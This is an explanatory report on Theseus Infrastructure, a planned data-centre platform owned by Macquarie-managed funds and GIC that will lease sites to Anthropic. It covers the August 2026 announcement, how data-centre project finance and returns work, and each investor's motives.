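# Macquarie and GIC as owners of Anthropic's data centres: Theseus Infrastructure

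## What Macquarie, GIC and Anthropic agreed in August 2026

Theseus Infrastructure is a new company that will build data centres and lease them to Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models. Its two owners will be Macquarie Asset Management, part of the Australian financial group Macquarie, and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves and also holds shares in Anthropic. Macquarie Asset Management will invest through funds it manages. The three parties announced the plan on 10 August 2026 but did not publish a price, location or lease terms.

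A data centre houses computers and keeps them powered and cooled. The largest AI data centres draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, and cost more than most companies can pay from their own funds. Business Standard's *Anthropic, Macquarie and GIC form partnership to build AI data centres* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes banks and institutional investors as rushing to back them. Such investors have long owned airports and power grids, which collect income from many users for decades. A Theseus data centre would also collect income under a long contract, but mostly from one young company. Supporters and sceptics of such deals disagree about whether that makes it infrastructure or a concentrated bet on Anthropic.

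### Who does what

The main first-hand account is the joint press release that Macquarie (2026) published on the day, which has three short paragraphs of substance. It describes Theseus as a platform, a company that investors set up to develop and own a series of similar projects, each financed separately. Theseus will develop and operate the data centres and lease them to Anthropic "under long-term agreements".

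Macquarie's contribution will come from infrastructure funds it manages, which pool clients' money and invest it in long-lived assets such as airports, grids and data centres. Macquarie earns a fee for managing them. GIC is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investor that manages a country's reserves or savings. The money at risk in Theseus therefore belongs mostly to Macquarie's clients and the Singaporean state, and much less to Macquarie's own shareholders.

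Projects like these normally combine two kinds of money. Equity is the owners' money: it gets paid last and bears losses first. Debt is borrowed money, which the project must repay before the owners receive anything. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion, of which lenders supply $700 million and owners $300 million. If the site later sells for $800 million, the lenders recover everything and the owners get back $100 million, a third of what they put in. (The figures are only an illustration; Theseus has published no such split.)

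The release settles some of the roles in a project and is silent on others.

| Role | Party named in the release |
|---|---|
| Finding sites | All three parties together, at first in the United States |
| Developing and operating the data centres | Theseus |
| Owning the platform | Macquarie-managed funds and GIC |
| Supplying equity for each project | Macquarie-managed funds and GIC for the majority; nobody named for the rest |
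| Lending | Nobody named |
| Renting | Anthropic, as "anchor tenant" |
| Buying the chips | Nobody named |
| Covering any rise in consumers' electricity prices | Anthropic |

### What the wording leaves open

Macquarie's funds and GIC have agreed to "fund the majority of the equity for each project". In the example above, a majority of the equity is anything over $150 million, so the two investors could meet this commitment by paying just over 15% of the project's cost. The remaining equity might come from a local developer contributing the land, later investors, or Anthropic itself.

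Some press reports filled this gap with their own claims. In *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, Dina (2026) wrote that Anthropic will neither build nor fund the sites, although the same article gives the "majority" wording a few lines later. ai-CIO's *Anthropic, GIC, Macquarie Team Up on Data Center Development* said the investors would own and fund the venture and did not mention a majority. Bloomberg's phrase, "a bulk of the equity", is closer to the original wording. Whether Anthropic invests its own money has some practical importance, because a tenant with money in a building loses more by leaving.

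An "anchor tenant" is the main tenant, whose lease makes it possible to finance a building, but it need not be the only tenant. In a shopping centre, for example, a department store signs first, the developer borrows against that lease, and smaller shops fill the remaining space. Dina wrote that the sites would serve Anthropic "alone". This may well be the intention, since each facility will, according to the release, be "purpose-built" around Anthropic's needs, but nothing in the release would stop Theseus from letting spare space to somebody else.

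The release also does not make clear how far the parties had got by 10 August. It says they "will work together to identify and develop new sites", which suggests they had not yet chosen the first one. It does not say that Anthropic had signed a lease.

The parties left out nearly all the other figures an investor would ask for, including the total investment, power capacity, timetable, rent and length of the leases. "Long-term" can mean quite different things in this market. They also did not mention debt or credit support, which is a promise by a stronger company to pay if the tenant does not.

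More details are public about other Anthropic projects. Ten days later, Dina (2026), in *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*, reported on a 2,900-acre site in Texas with Anthropic as its anchor tenant. The investment firm Eagle Point was lending about $1.3 billion of a $16 billion package, and Google was backing the senior debt, the loans that are repaid first. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Texas project already had lenders, while Theseus was still a plan for future projects.

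### The building and the chips

The biggest omission in the release is whether the agreement covers accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The release uses only the term "data center infrastructure", which could mean the shell alone (the land, building, power connection and cooling) or the shell with the accelerators inside it.

Anthropic's earlier deals suggest that this one covers only the shell. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind one build-out for Anthropic, with the chips and buildings financed separately. Roughly $35 billion paid for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Broadcom, the chip company, conditionally supports much of that debt in case Anthropic stops paying. Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity.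 Fluidstack, which develops and runs data centres, rents the buildings as an intermediary, and Google has promised conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying its rent.

About 70% of the borrowed money in that case therefore paid for chips. Bloomberg's report in Business Standard names Google, not Broadcom, as the backstop for the $35 billion chip loan, but Epoch AI gives a more detailed account that separates the two guarantees. Anthropic has continued to finance its chips separately from its buildings. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of Broadcom notes, a form of loan, that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of being paid in cash.

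If Theseus follows this pattern, Macquarie's funds and GIC will own the cheaper and longer-lived part of each data centre, and someone else will own the chips, which go out of date fastest. That would suit investors who normally buy airports and grids. This split is an inference from Anthropic's other deals, and the parties could still decide to put chips into the platform.

### The position in December 2026

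By early December 2026, almost four months after the announcement, there were no reports of a first Theseus site, a lender or a management team. This is only weak evidence of trouble, because a large data centre needs land, permits and a power connection before its developer has much to announce, and the parties had said they still had to find the sites.

In the meantime, Anthropic published a good deal about its data centres in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October. A company submits this document to the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The filing gives large totals for the leases that Anthropic has signed, but Theseus may not account for any of them. In *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Global Data Center Hub (2026) picks out one partner from the filing, Fluidstack, as a provider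 of development and operations services.

An amended filing followed on 2 November. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) drew from it a figure of $213.8 billion for arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that carry termination rights. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this to fall due by the end of September 2027. A lease on a Theseus site that still lacked financing would belong in this group, but the total does not show whether the group includes one.

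### Why Anthropic rents

Anthropic's strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments", according to its S-1, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub. A large site can take years to plan, connect and build, whereas Anthropic arranges its computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. If it waited to choose its chips before committing to a building, it would have nowhere to put them. Anthropic runs its models on accelerators from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and leasing the building shell early lets it choose among them later, within the limits of the building's power and cooling.

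Delay has also been expensive. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that customer demand has consistently exceeded its computing power, and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reported in October that the company was pressing its partners to hurry, because each server that starts running sooner could be "wildly profitable".

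Anthropic leases data centres instead of owning them mainly to leave more capital for chips and research. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, about 3% of its revenue of $16.3 billion. It had $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but also had compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. In exchange for keeping its capital free, Anthropic commits to lease payments that may outlast several generations of hardware. Some of its power and data centre arrangements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise annually, while its chip leases with Broadcom run for five years.

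Leasing from investors also makes Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have supplied most of its computing and are also its shareholders, customers and competitors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the warning in the S-1 that such suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic is addressing this risk through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases accelerators itself and places them in dedicated facilities. Outside partners secure the land, power and buildings, then run the sites. The first facility opened in 2026.

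Anthropic was using this approach before it was called Anthropic Direct. In 2025 it announced a $50 billion investment in custom-built sites with Fluidstack in Texas and New York. By June 2026, Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, with a combined capacity of over a gigawatt, according to Dallas Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Theseus closely fits the partner's role in Anthropic Direct, although the August release does not use that name.

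Partners of this kind borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent, and so far that promise has often needed outside backing. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* noted that Anthropic lacked a strong credit rating and that Google had stepped in as guarantor for a data centre in Louisiana. Anthropic also discussed Google's support for the leases it was negotiating in June. Nobody has named a guarantor for Theseus. The owners may have one they have not disclosed, or may expect to find one when they approach lenders. They may also be willing to rely on Anthropic's rent alone, which would make Theseus more dependent on Anthropic's ability to pay than the deals that Google backs.

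## How the owner of a leased data centre earns a return

An unfinished data centre with no tenant is a risky investment because it may fail to get power or find a tenant. Once it is running, with a tenant committed for 15 or 20 years, it produces a predictable income, and many investors will lend against that income or buy the building outright. They often value it at more than it cost to build because those risks have passed. Investors such as Macquarie and GIC can invest earlier, while the risks remain, and own the more valuable building once it is running and leased.

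Theseus has no project that shows how this works, so the examples here are two other sites linked to Anthropic. Hut 8 (2025), a US energy and data centre company, is building River Bend, the Louisiana site whose rent Google guarantees. Fluidstack holds the lease, and Quartr's *Hut 8 (HUT) Partnership summary* lists Anthropic as the main AI customer. In Texas, Riot Platforms (2026), a bitcoin miner that now also builds data centres, is developing a site at Rockdale for a tenant it describes only as a leading AI lab. Bloomberg identified the tenant as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). Riot disclosed the lease on 10 August, the day Theseus was announced.

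### The stages of a project

A project usually passes through five stages. Each removes a risk, which makes the next round of money easier or cheaper to raise.

| Stage | What the owner gains | Risk that ends |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | A site with permission to build and a firm electricity supply | The site turns out to be unusable |
| Signed lease | A tenant and an agreed rent | The building stands empty or lets too cheaply |
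| Construction loan | Most of the money to build | The owner cannot fund the work |
| Completion | Rent | Delays and cost overruns |
| Refinancing or sale | Cash from the finished building | A short-term loan falls due with nothing to replace it |

The risk that the tenant stops paying begins with the lease, and the owner sheds it only by selling.

Land accounts for 7% of the cost of a new data centre site and power infrastructure for 21%, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, which reports on a cost guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Getting electricity is harder than buying land. In some markets it takes more than ten years, according to the *Midyear Outlook* (2026) by CBRE, another large property firm. Google, Meta and others have therefore bid up the price of sites that already have power, as CoStar News' *Prices for land with power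 access jump 51%* (2026) reported. The owner mostly uses equity at this stage, since a lender has little to seize if the site never gets a power connection.

Tenants usually sign a lease well before the building is finished. CBRE (2026) found that by mid-2026 tenants had committed to 80% of the capacity under construction in the main North American markets. Riot's tenant has leased 191 megawatts (MW) for 20 years, and Riot expects about $9.1 billion of revenue over that time. The tenant can extend the lease twice, for five years each time.

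How much of the rent the owner keeps depends on who pays the running costs. Hut 8 leases out River Bend on a "triple net" basis, under which the tenant normally pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Hut 8 therefore expects to keep $6.9 billion of the $7.0 billion it will collect over 15 years. Riot expects to keep 80% to 90%. Many landlords also protect themselves against tenants that leave rented space idle. Take-or-pay clauses, which require a tenant to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it, are spreading to electricity. CBRE reports minimum charges of 60% to 85% of the power a tenant has reserved.

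With a strong enough lease, the owner can borrow most of the cost of construction. Hut 8 first planned a bank loan for 85% of River Bend's cost at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark US overnight interest rate, according to New Project Media's *JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs to back Hut 8's Louisiana data center*. It then raised the planned loan to 90% at a slightly higher margin, but in April 2026 it sold $3.25 billion of bonds instead. The law firm Milbank (2026) put the bonds at 95% of the project's cost, a record for a bond of this kind. About $184 million of the money repaid equity that Hut 8 had already put in, according to Pulse 2.0's *Hut 8*, so the company recovered cash before the building was finished. If the project fails, the bondholders can claim the project but not Hut 8's other assets.

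Riot needs outside backing for Rockdale too. When it announced the lease, it was still finalising a guarantee from a company with an investment-grade credit rating. It had taken a $573 million interim loan from Morgan Stanley to order equipment. It hopes eventually to borrow 80% to 90% of the cost.

Rent begins at completion, which at Rockdale means December 2027 for the first half of the building and June 2028 for the rest. Property investors call a building "stabilised" once it is finished, occupied and earning rent. A lender can then base its loan on the building's value, which may be well above its cost. Riot had spent about $90 million on a smaller project for the chip company AMD, and in August it was close to borrowing $180 million against it. The loan would return what Riot had spent and provide about $90 million more, while Riot kept the building. The AMD project cost only about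 $3.6 million per megawatt, however, so the owner of a new AI data centre would struggle to borrow twice what it had spent.

Riot plans to put the AMD money into the Rockdale building for the AI lab. A platform such as Theseus could grow in the same way, with each finished site helping to pay for the next. The property firm JLL expects lenders to make more than $700 billion of such long-term loans on finished data centres over 30 months (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record*, JLL release).

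Some projects avoid refinancing. River Bend's bonds last 16.5 years, long enough to cover construction and the 15-year lease, and the rent repays them in full (Hut 8, 2026). This is safer, but much of the rent goes to bondholders for the whole lease.

### Three measures of return

Investors compare projects using a few ratios, all based on net operating income, which is the money a building earns before its owner pays interest or tax.

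- Net operating income = a year's rent − the running costs that the owner bears
- Yield on cost = net operating income ÷ what the project cost to build
- Capitalisation rate = net operating income ÷ the price a buyer pays

Yield on cost measures a building's annual income against what the owner spent to develop it. The capitalisation rate measures that income against the price buyers will pay for the finished building. Buyers accept a lower rate, and so pay a higher price, if they trust the tenant and expect the rent to last. Interest rates also affect the rate they accept, because they could lend to a government instead.

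Put together, the two ratios show whether the project has created any value:

Sale price ÷ building cost = yield on cost ÷ capitalisation rate

A building with a 10% yield on cost is worth 1.25 times what it cost to build if buyers accept an 8% yield, but only what it cost if they demand 10%.

Net operating income slightly overstates what the owner earns. Hut 8 notes that its version leaves out head-office costs and depreciation, the gradual loss of value as equipment ages. The cost of replacing a cooling system in year 15, for example, does not appear in the figure until then, if at all.

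### A worked example

Theseus has not published its terms, so the figures below are invented. They describe a 100 MW shell without chips. Landlords in this market charge for the power available to the tenant's computers, so they quote rent per kilowatt per month.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building cost | 100 MW × $12 million | $1,200 million |
| Annual rent | 100,000 kW × $110 × 12 months | $132 million |
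| Owner's running costs | Assumed | $12 million |
| Net operating income | $132 million − $12 million | $120 million |
| Yield on cost | $120 million ÷ $1,200 million | 10% |
| Debt | 70% of cost | $840 million |
| Equity | 30% of cost | $360 million |
| Annual interest | $840 million × 6.5% | $54.6 million |
| Left for the owners | $120 million − $54.6 million | $65.4 million |
| Annual return on equity | $65.4 million ÷ $360 million | About 18% |

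Without debt, the owners would earn 10%. Borrowing lifts this to 18% because each borrowed dollar earns 10 cents a year and costs 6.5 cents, and the owners keep the difference. They have borrowed $2.33 for every dollar of their own, so they gain 2.33 × 3.5 cents, or about 8 cents, on top of the original 10.

Borrowing magnifies losses in the same way. If net operating income fell by a quarter, to $90 million, the owners' share would drop by almost half, to $35.4 million, because the interest bill would not change.

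If the owners sell the building as soon as it is finished and the tenant has moved in, their return depends on the capitalisation rate.

| Capitalisation rate | Sale price | Left after repaying debt | Gain or loss on $360 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2,000 million | $1,160 million | +$800 million |
| 8% | $1,500 million | $660 million | +$300 million |
| 12% | $1,000 million | $160 million | −$200 million |

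The building, the tenant and the current rent are the same in all three rows. At 6%, buyers treat the rent almost like a bond payment from a strong company. At 12%, they doubt the rent will last, and the owners lose more than half their money even though the tenant has paid on time.

### How the example compares with 2026 prices

The building cost is realistic but low. Cushman & Wakefield puts the cost of new sites in the United States and Canada at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt, excluding chips, according to CRE Daily. Riot expects to pay $11 million to $12 million. River Bend costs about $14 million if the bonds cover 95% of the cost, and CBRE gives $14 million to $16 million for the most demanding buildings. Costs per megawatt have risen by an average of 21% since late 2024, so older deals are a poor guide to current costs.

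The rent of $110 is low. Tenants taking more than 20 MW paid an average of $141 per kilowatt a month at the end of 2025, before electricity, according to JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2026). Asking rents for large spaces rose 6.7% in the first half of 2026, according to CBRE.

The headline rents on the two Anthropic-linked leases are higher still, but they are averages over many years of rising rent. River Bend's rent averages about $159 per kilowatt a month over 15 years and rises by 3% a year, which implies that it starts at about $128. Rockdale's averages $199 over 20 years. Riot has not disclosed the annual increase, but 3% is consistent with both the value of the first 20 years and the extra $7 billion it expects from the two extensions. At that rate, rent would start at about $148.

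The example understates both rent and cost, so the two errors largely cancel out. River Bend's first full year of income would be about 11% of its cost, and Rockdale's between 12% and 15%, compared with 10% in the example. If a 100 MW building cost $14 million per megawatt and rented at JLL's average of $141, with the same running costs, the yield on cost would be 11.2% and the owners would earn about 22% on their equity instead of 18%. The example's round numbers therefore give a cautious estimate of the return.

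An interest rate of 6.5% is about right for a project with strong backing. River Bend's bonds pay 6.192%, and Hut 8 sold a second set in June, for a site called Beacon Point, at 6.129% (Hut 8, 2026). Theseus might pay more. Construction loans for tenants without a strong credit rating typically cost 2 to 3 percentage points more than loans for the largest technology companies, according to Steele. At 9%, interest in the example would rise to $75.6 million and the owners' return would fall to about 12%. The extra interest varies, though. Meridian Arc raised $5.7 billion at 6.25% in the market for lower-rated bonds, for an Indiana campus that Fluidstack rents, CBRE reported.

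The example assumes less borrowing than is usual in the market. If the owners borrowed 90% of the cost, the top of Riot's intended range, they would put in only $120 million and earn over 40% a year on it. They would also have almost no protection against a fall in the data centre's value. A sale at a capitalisation rate of 12% would wipe out their investment and leave the lenders $80 million short.

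Sale prices are the hardest input to check, because buyers rarely publish capitalisation rates. The example's three sale values come to $20 million, $15 million and $10 million per megawatt. In one deal CBRE lists for early 2026, the investment firm Blue Owl paid $860 million for 72 MW, or about $12 million per megawatt. Another deal valued three sites totalling 288 MW at $7.8 billion once fully running, or $27 million per megawatt. All these sites are in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, where almost nothing is vacant, so the deals are a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for a remote site leased to one AI company.

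### What the example leaves out

The owner owes interest on its debt before the tenant starts paying rent. If it borrowed the $840 million evenly over two years of construction, the interest over that period would be about $55 million. Adding this to the project's cost lowers the yield from 10% to 9.6%.

Repaying the loan makes a much bigger difference. In the example, the owners pay only interest and still owe the full $840 million at the end. If they had to repay it in equal annual instalments over a 15-year lease, as lenders to a single-tenant building might well require, they would pay about $89 million a year. That would leave about $31 million, a cash return of 8.5% on their equity. They would own the building free of debt when the lease ended, and their profit would depend heavily on its value then.

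Rising rent increases the owners' return. GlobeSt's *North American Data Center Vacancy to Remain Zero for Several Years* (2026) reported that rents under data centre leases now typically rise by 3% or more a year. If rent and running costs in the example both rose by 3% a year, net operating income would reach about $157 million in the tenth year. Interest on the original loan would still be $54.6 million, so the owners' annual return before any loan repayment would rise to 28%.

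Tax, the fund manager's fees and the costs of a sale would all reduce what investors finally receive.

### Why building can earn more than collecting rent

If the owners in the example sell at a capitalisation rate of 8%, they gain $300 million, equal to four and a half years of rent after interest. At a rate of 6%, the gain equals twelve years of that income.

They also get the money sooner. If they put in all $360 million at the start, build for two years, collect rent for one year and then sell at 8%, they earn about 26% a year, ignoring the omitted costs. If they instead keep the building for 15 years of flat rent and then sell at the same price, they collect more than twice as much money in total, but their return falls to just under 15% a year. Sheldon's *CRE Services a Quiet Champion of the Data Center Boom* gives 18 to 36 months to develop a data centre, so two years is a reasonable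 guess for the building time.

Owners who sell a data centre give up its future rent to the buyer. Their gain comes from the gap between the 10% they earn for taking on an unbuilt project and the 8% a buyer accepts for a finished one. Macquarie has profited from this kind of growth before. Aligned, a data centre company it owned from 2018, grew from two working sites to 51 campuses before Macquarie completed its sale in July (Macquarie, 2026).

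Owners who want to keep the building can take out part of the gain by borrowing against it. With the building worth $1.5 billion, a new loan for 70% of its value would raise $1,050 million. After repaying the original $840 million loan, the owners would have $210 million in cash and $150 million of their original equity still in the project. At the same interest rate, their annual return on that equity would be about 35%. JLL's *Rise of the Data Centers* (2025) describes bonds backed by finished data centres as an alternative to selling the buildings. Issuers sold $17 billion of such bonds in the first half of 2026, according to Steele.

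Outright sales are much rarer. CBRE counted only $1.7 billion of them in the same six months and blamed a shortage of finished buildings for sale. Knight Frank, a British property firm, says in its *Data Centres Global Forecast Report 2026* (2026) that the size of individual data centres also makes them hard to sell, so owners tend to keep them together in a platform. It expected more single sales, and lower capitalisation rates, later in 2026. For now, most claims about the value of a large AI data centre are based on lenders' valuations and a handful of deals.

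The profit from building is also at risk because the owner often fixes the rent before it knows the final cost. If the example's cost rose by 21%, the average increase since late 2024, the yield on cost would fall to 8.3%, and a sale at an 8% yield would gain only $48 million. Even with about 1% of space vacant, developers keep their prices competitive to win tenants years in advance, according to JLL's Andrew Batson, whom Steele quotes. Tenants therefore get some of the value that scarcity would otherwise give to owners.

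### What different infrastructure funds aim for

Infrastructure funds differ mainly in how much of this risk they accept. The annual return targets below are rough industry conventions. Managers define the risk categories differently, and some quote returns before fees.

| Type of fund | What it would buy | Main source of return | Rough annual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | A finished data centre with a long lease to a strong tenant | Rent | 6% to 9% |
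| Value-added | A working site that needs expansion, new tenants or better financing | Rent and a higher sale price | 10% to 15% |
| Development-stage | Land, power rights or an unbuilt project | The gain from building | 15% or more |

In the example, the builders' 26% return would suit a development-stage fund, though the omitted costs would lower it. If a core fund bought the data centre for $1.5 billion without borrowing, its starting return would be 8%. Both funds could be satisfied with the deal, because the core fund would not have taken on the risks of connecting the power and completing construction.

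Theseus covers the full range of investments in the table. Developing sites from the beginning calls for a development-stage return, while holding them under long leases is closer to core investing. Neither Macquarie nor GIC has published a return target for Theseus.

How long Macquarie keeps Theseus's first sites may depend on the type of fund it invests through. A closed-end fund has to return its clients' money by a set date, which pushes it towards selling, while an open-end fund can keep collecting rent indefinitely. CBRE reports that data centre investors are moving towards open-end funds, attracted by long leases and predictable income. The announcement does not specify the type of fund, so the owners could hold the sites for the long term or sell them soon after the tenant moves in.

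## Why Macquarie and GIC each want these assets

Macquarie and GIC have said almost nothing about why they want to own data centres for Anthropic. In the joint release, Macquarie and its partners mention demand for Claude, Macquarie's expertise in "developing, financing, and operating large-scale digital infrastructure", and GIC's long experience as an infrastructure investor. These are reasons for Anthropic to choose the two firms, but they don't explain what either firm hopes to gain.

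The rest is inference from how each firm earns its money and who judges it. Macquarie Asset Management invests mostly for clients and earns its largest fees when it builds up a business and sells it at a good price. GIC has a single client, the government of Singapore, which judges it on its returns above inflation over 20 years. GIC also owned shares in Anthropic before agreeing to become the company's landlord.

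### How Macquarie earns its fees

Macquarie Asset Management charges its clients an annual base fee for managing their money. It can also earn a performance fee, a share of the profit when a fund or investment beats an agreed benchmark. Macquarie (2026) reported that in the year to March 2026 the asset manager earned A$1,453 million in base fees from private markets, the business that includes its infrastructure funds, and A$1,381 million in performance fees. Performance fees rose 65% from the previous year, while base fees from private markets fell slightly.

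The base fees were about 0.7% of the A$218 billion of equity that the business manages. For unlisted funds, Macquarie measures this equity as the money clients have committed minus what it has returned to them. A successful sale reduces the total because clients get their money back, while a fall in markets does not directly affect it. Macquarie gave asset sales as one reason for the slight fall in base fees. To replace that income, it has to raise new money and find something to invest it in.

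The example in the previous section shows why a manager might still want to sell. Suppose a Macquarie fund supplied all $360 million of the equity, and Macquarie could keep 20% of any profit above a return of 8% a year. These terms are common in the industry, but Macquarie has not published those for Theseus. If the fund sold the building after three years at a capitalisation rate of 8%, Macquarie would earn a performance fee of about $54 million, compared with only about $7.5 million in base fees over the same period.

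If the fund instead kept the building for 15 years of flat rent, its clients would not reach their 8% return until year 12, and Macquarie would earn no performance fee before then. The fee would be larger, at about $200 million, but most of it would come with the sale in year 17, when many closed-end funds would already have wound up.

Macquarie has much less of its own money at risk. At the end of March it had A$3.0 billion invested in its private-markets funds, equal to about 1.4% of the equity it manages for others. If a data centre fails, the clients bear nearly all the loss, and Macquarie mainly loses a performance fee it might have earned. Its next fund would also be harder to sell, which would hurt Macquarie because it constantly needs new commitments.

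Macquarie now depends more on private markets than it used to. In December 2025 it sold most of its North American and European business in listed shares and bonds to the Japanese group Nomura. Private markets' share of the division's base fees rose from 51% in the six months to September 2025 to 65% in the next six months. In Macquarie's *2026 Full Year Results Presentation* (2026), its chief executive, Shemara Wikramanayake, told analysts that the private markets business had raised more than A$20 billion over the year, invested more than A$25 billion and had just over A$21 billion left to invest. Macquarie could put some of that money into Theseus.

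Performance fees are also irregular. Morningstar's *Investment decisions in overvalued bank drive strong results* describes asset management revenue as steadier than investment banking revenue, but still volatile. Macquarie earned A$756 million of performance fees in the six months to September 2025, almost as much as in the whole previous financial year, and A$625 million in the next six months. A platform that finishes a new site every year or two could make those fees a little more regular, if the fund sold the sites one at a time.

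### The data centre companies Macquarie built up and sold

Macquarie has already bought, built up and sold two large data centre companies. The first it sold was AirTrunk, an Australian company that builds data centres for large cloud and internet businesses. Macquarie Asia Infrastructure Fund 2 led a group that bought 88% of AirTrunk in April 2020, in a deal that valued the company at more than A$3 billion, according to Macquarie (2020). Macquarie's *Supporting the growth of leading hyperscale data centres* reports that AirTrunk had five data centres at the time, in Australia, Singapore and Hong Kong, with a total capacity of 450 MW.

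In September 2024, Macquarie and its partner, the Canadian pension manager PSP Investments, agreed to sell the whole 88% at an enterprise value of more than A$24 billion (Macquarie, 2024). Enterprise value counts a company's debt as well as its equity. The buyers were CPP Investments, another Canadian pension investor, and funds run by Blackstone. Blackstone (2024) called the deal its largest investment in the Asia-Pacific region.

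The second company, Aligned, was larger. Macquarie had owned it since 2018, and in October 2025 agreed to sell it at an enterprise value of about US$40 billion, on behalf of two of its infrastructure funds and the clients who had invested alongside them (Macquarie, 2025). Macquarie described this as the largest data centre deal to date. The buyers, the AI Infrastructure Partnership, BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, completed the purchase on 21 July 2026.

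| Company | Bought | Size when bought | Sale agreed | Enterprise value at sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirTrunk | 2020 | 5 data centres, 450 MW | September 2024 | More than A$24 billion |
| Aligned | 2018 | 2 data centres, 85 MW | October 2025 | About US$40 billion |

Neither price is enough to work out how much Macquarie's clients made. AirTrunk's value rose about eightfold in four and a half years, but much of the increase would have come from money that its owners and lenders put into new sites. If a company spends A$5 billion of borrowed money on buildings worth A$5 billion, its enterprise value rises by that amount, but its owners are no richer. The best evidence that clients did well is indirect. In the year to March 2026, Macquarie earned performance fees from Aligned's co-investors and from the fund that had led the purchase of AirTrunk, fees it would not have earned if those investments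 had missed their benchmarks.

The price of Aligned also covered capacity that had not yet been built. Macquarie put the company's capacity at more than 6.4 gigawatts by July 2026, including planned sites. By that measure, the buyers paid about $6 million per megawatt, well below the $12 million or more that investors have paid for finished data centres in Northern Virginia. They were buying land, power agreements and customer relationships as well as buildings. Macquarie could profit from Theseus in the same way before most of its sites are running.

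Macquarie Capital, the group's investment banking arm, has done something similar with Macquarie's own money. It sold its stake in the US company Prime Data Centers in the six months to March 2026. Its head, Michael Silverton, told analysts that the return was "very strong" and made up most of the division's investment gains for the period. The division usually holds such investments for three to five years.

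### What Theseus would give Macquarie

The parties announced Theseus 20 days after the sale of Aligned closed. Macquarie has not linked the two, but the timing fits a firm that has sold its biggest American data centre business and wants another. It had already started again in Asia. In March, Macquarie (2026) announced a venture with the South Korean technology company Gabia, in which a newer fund, Macquarie Asia-Pacific Infrastructure Fund 4, will help develop more than 100 MW. The partners plan to invest about $420 million over four to six years.

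Anthropic has agreed to be Theseus's anchor tenant before anyone has found the sites. Macquarie's funds therefore face much less risk of building data centres that nobody rents than they would with a new platform that had no tenant. A well-known tenant also makes it easier for Macquarie to raise money for the platform. How much these advantages are worth depends on what Anthropic has signed.

Macquarie's record is a weaker guide to Theseus than the two sale prices suggest. AirTrunk and Aligned each had several customers, while every Theseus site starts with the same customer. Much of the credit also belongs to the people who ran those companies. When the sale closed, Anton Moldan, a senior managing director at Macquarie Asset Management, praised Aligned's management team for its quality "in executing on the vision". That team, led by Andrew Schaap, now has new owners. Macquarie has experience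 choosing, financing and selling data centre companies, but it still has to find people to run Theseus.

Both sales also took place while AI infrastructure prices were rising quickly. The owners of Theseus will probably not sell for at least several years, when the market may be less favourable to sellers.

### How Singapore judges GIC

Singapore's government owns the reserves that GIC manages and asks GIC to preserve and increase their international purchasing power, so GIC has to earn more than global inflation over the long term. In GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government's Portfolio* (2026), the main measure of success is the annual return above inflation over 20 years. For the 20 years to March 2026, this was 3.4%, the lowest since 2020. Before inflation, the portfolio earned 5.6% a year in US dollars, enough to turn $1 million into about $3 million over that period.

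The number matters to ordinary Singaporeans because returns on the country's reserves help fund public services. The constitution lets the government spend up to half of the long-term return above inflation that it expects on reserves managed by GIC, the central bank and the state investor Temasek.

Each new figure drops the oldest year and adds the latest, so a single weak result may reflect what happened two decades ago. GIC's more recent returns are a better reason for it to want higher-earning assets. Over the five years to March 2026, it earned only 3.6% a year before inflation, while prices rose quickly around the world. GIC blamed inflation, higher interest rates, market volatility, geopolitical tension and its own caution. It had moved to a lower-risk portfolio, which it said "lowered overall returns". When it published the results in July, GIC (2026) said more gently that its focus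 on resilience had moderated returns in stronger markets.

In theory, a leased data centre could help with both problems. The building in the previous section earns 10% of its cost in the first year, well above GIC's long-term return, and the tenant commits to pay for many years. It earns more because it carries more risk. GIC has not published the return it expects from Theseus and does not publish the total size of its portfolio, so outsiders cannot judge how much Theseus could affect its overall return.

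GIC can also wait, because it manages the reserves as one permanent pool. The government can draw on reserves from earlier terms of office only in exceptional circumstances and with the president's agreement, as it did during the Covid-19 pandemic. GIC is therefore unlikely to need to sell a half-built data centre to raise cash.

### Whether the rent would protect GIC from inflation

GIC holds property, infrastructure and other real assets partly because their income can rise with prices. It expects inflation to be higher and more volatile in the coming years, as governments spend more on defence and on securing supply chains. Its infrastructure team looks mainly for assets with predictable income that also act as "a hedge against inflation".

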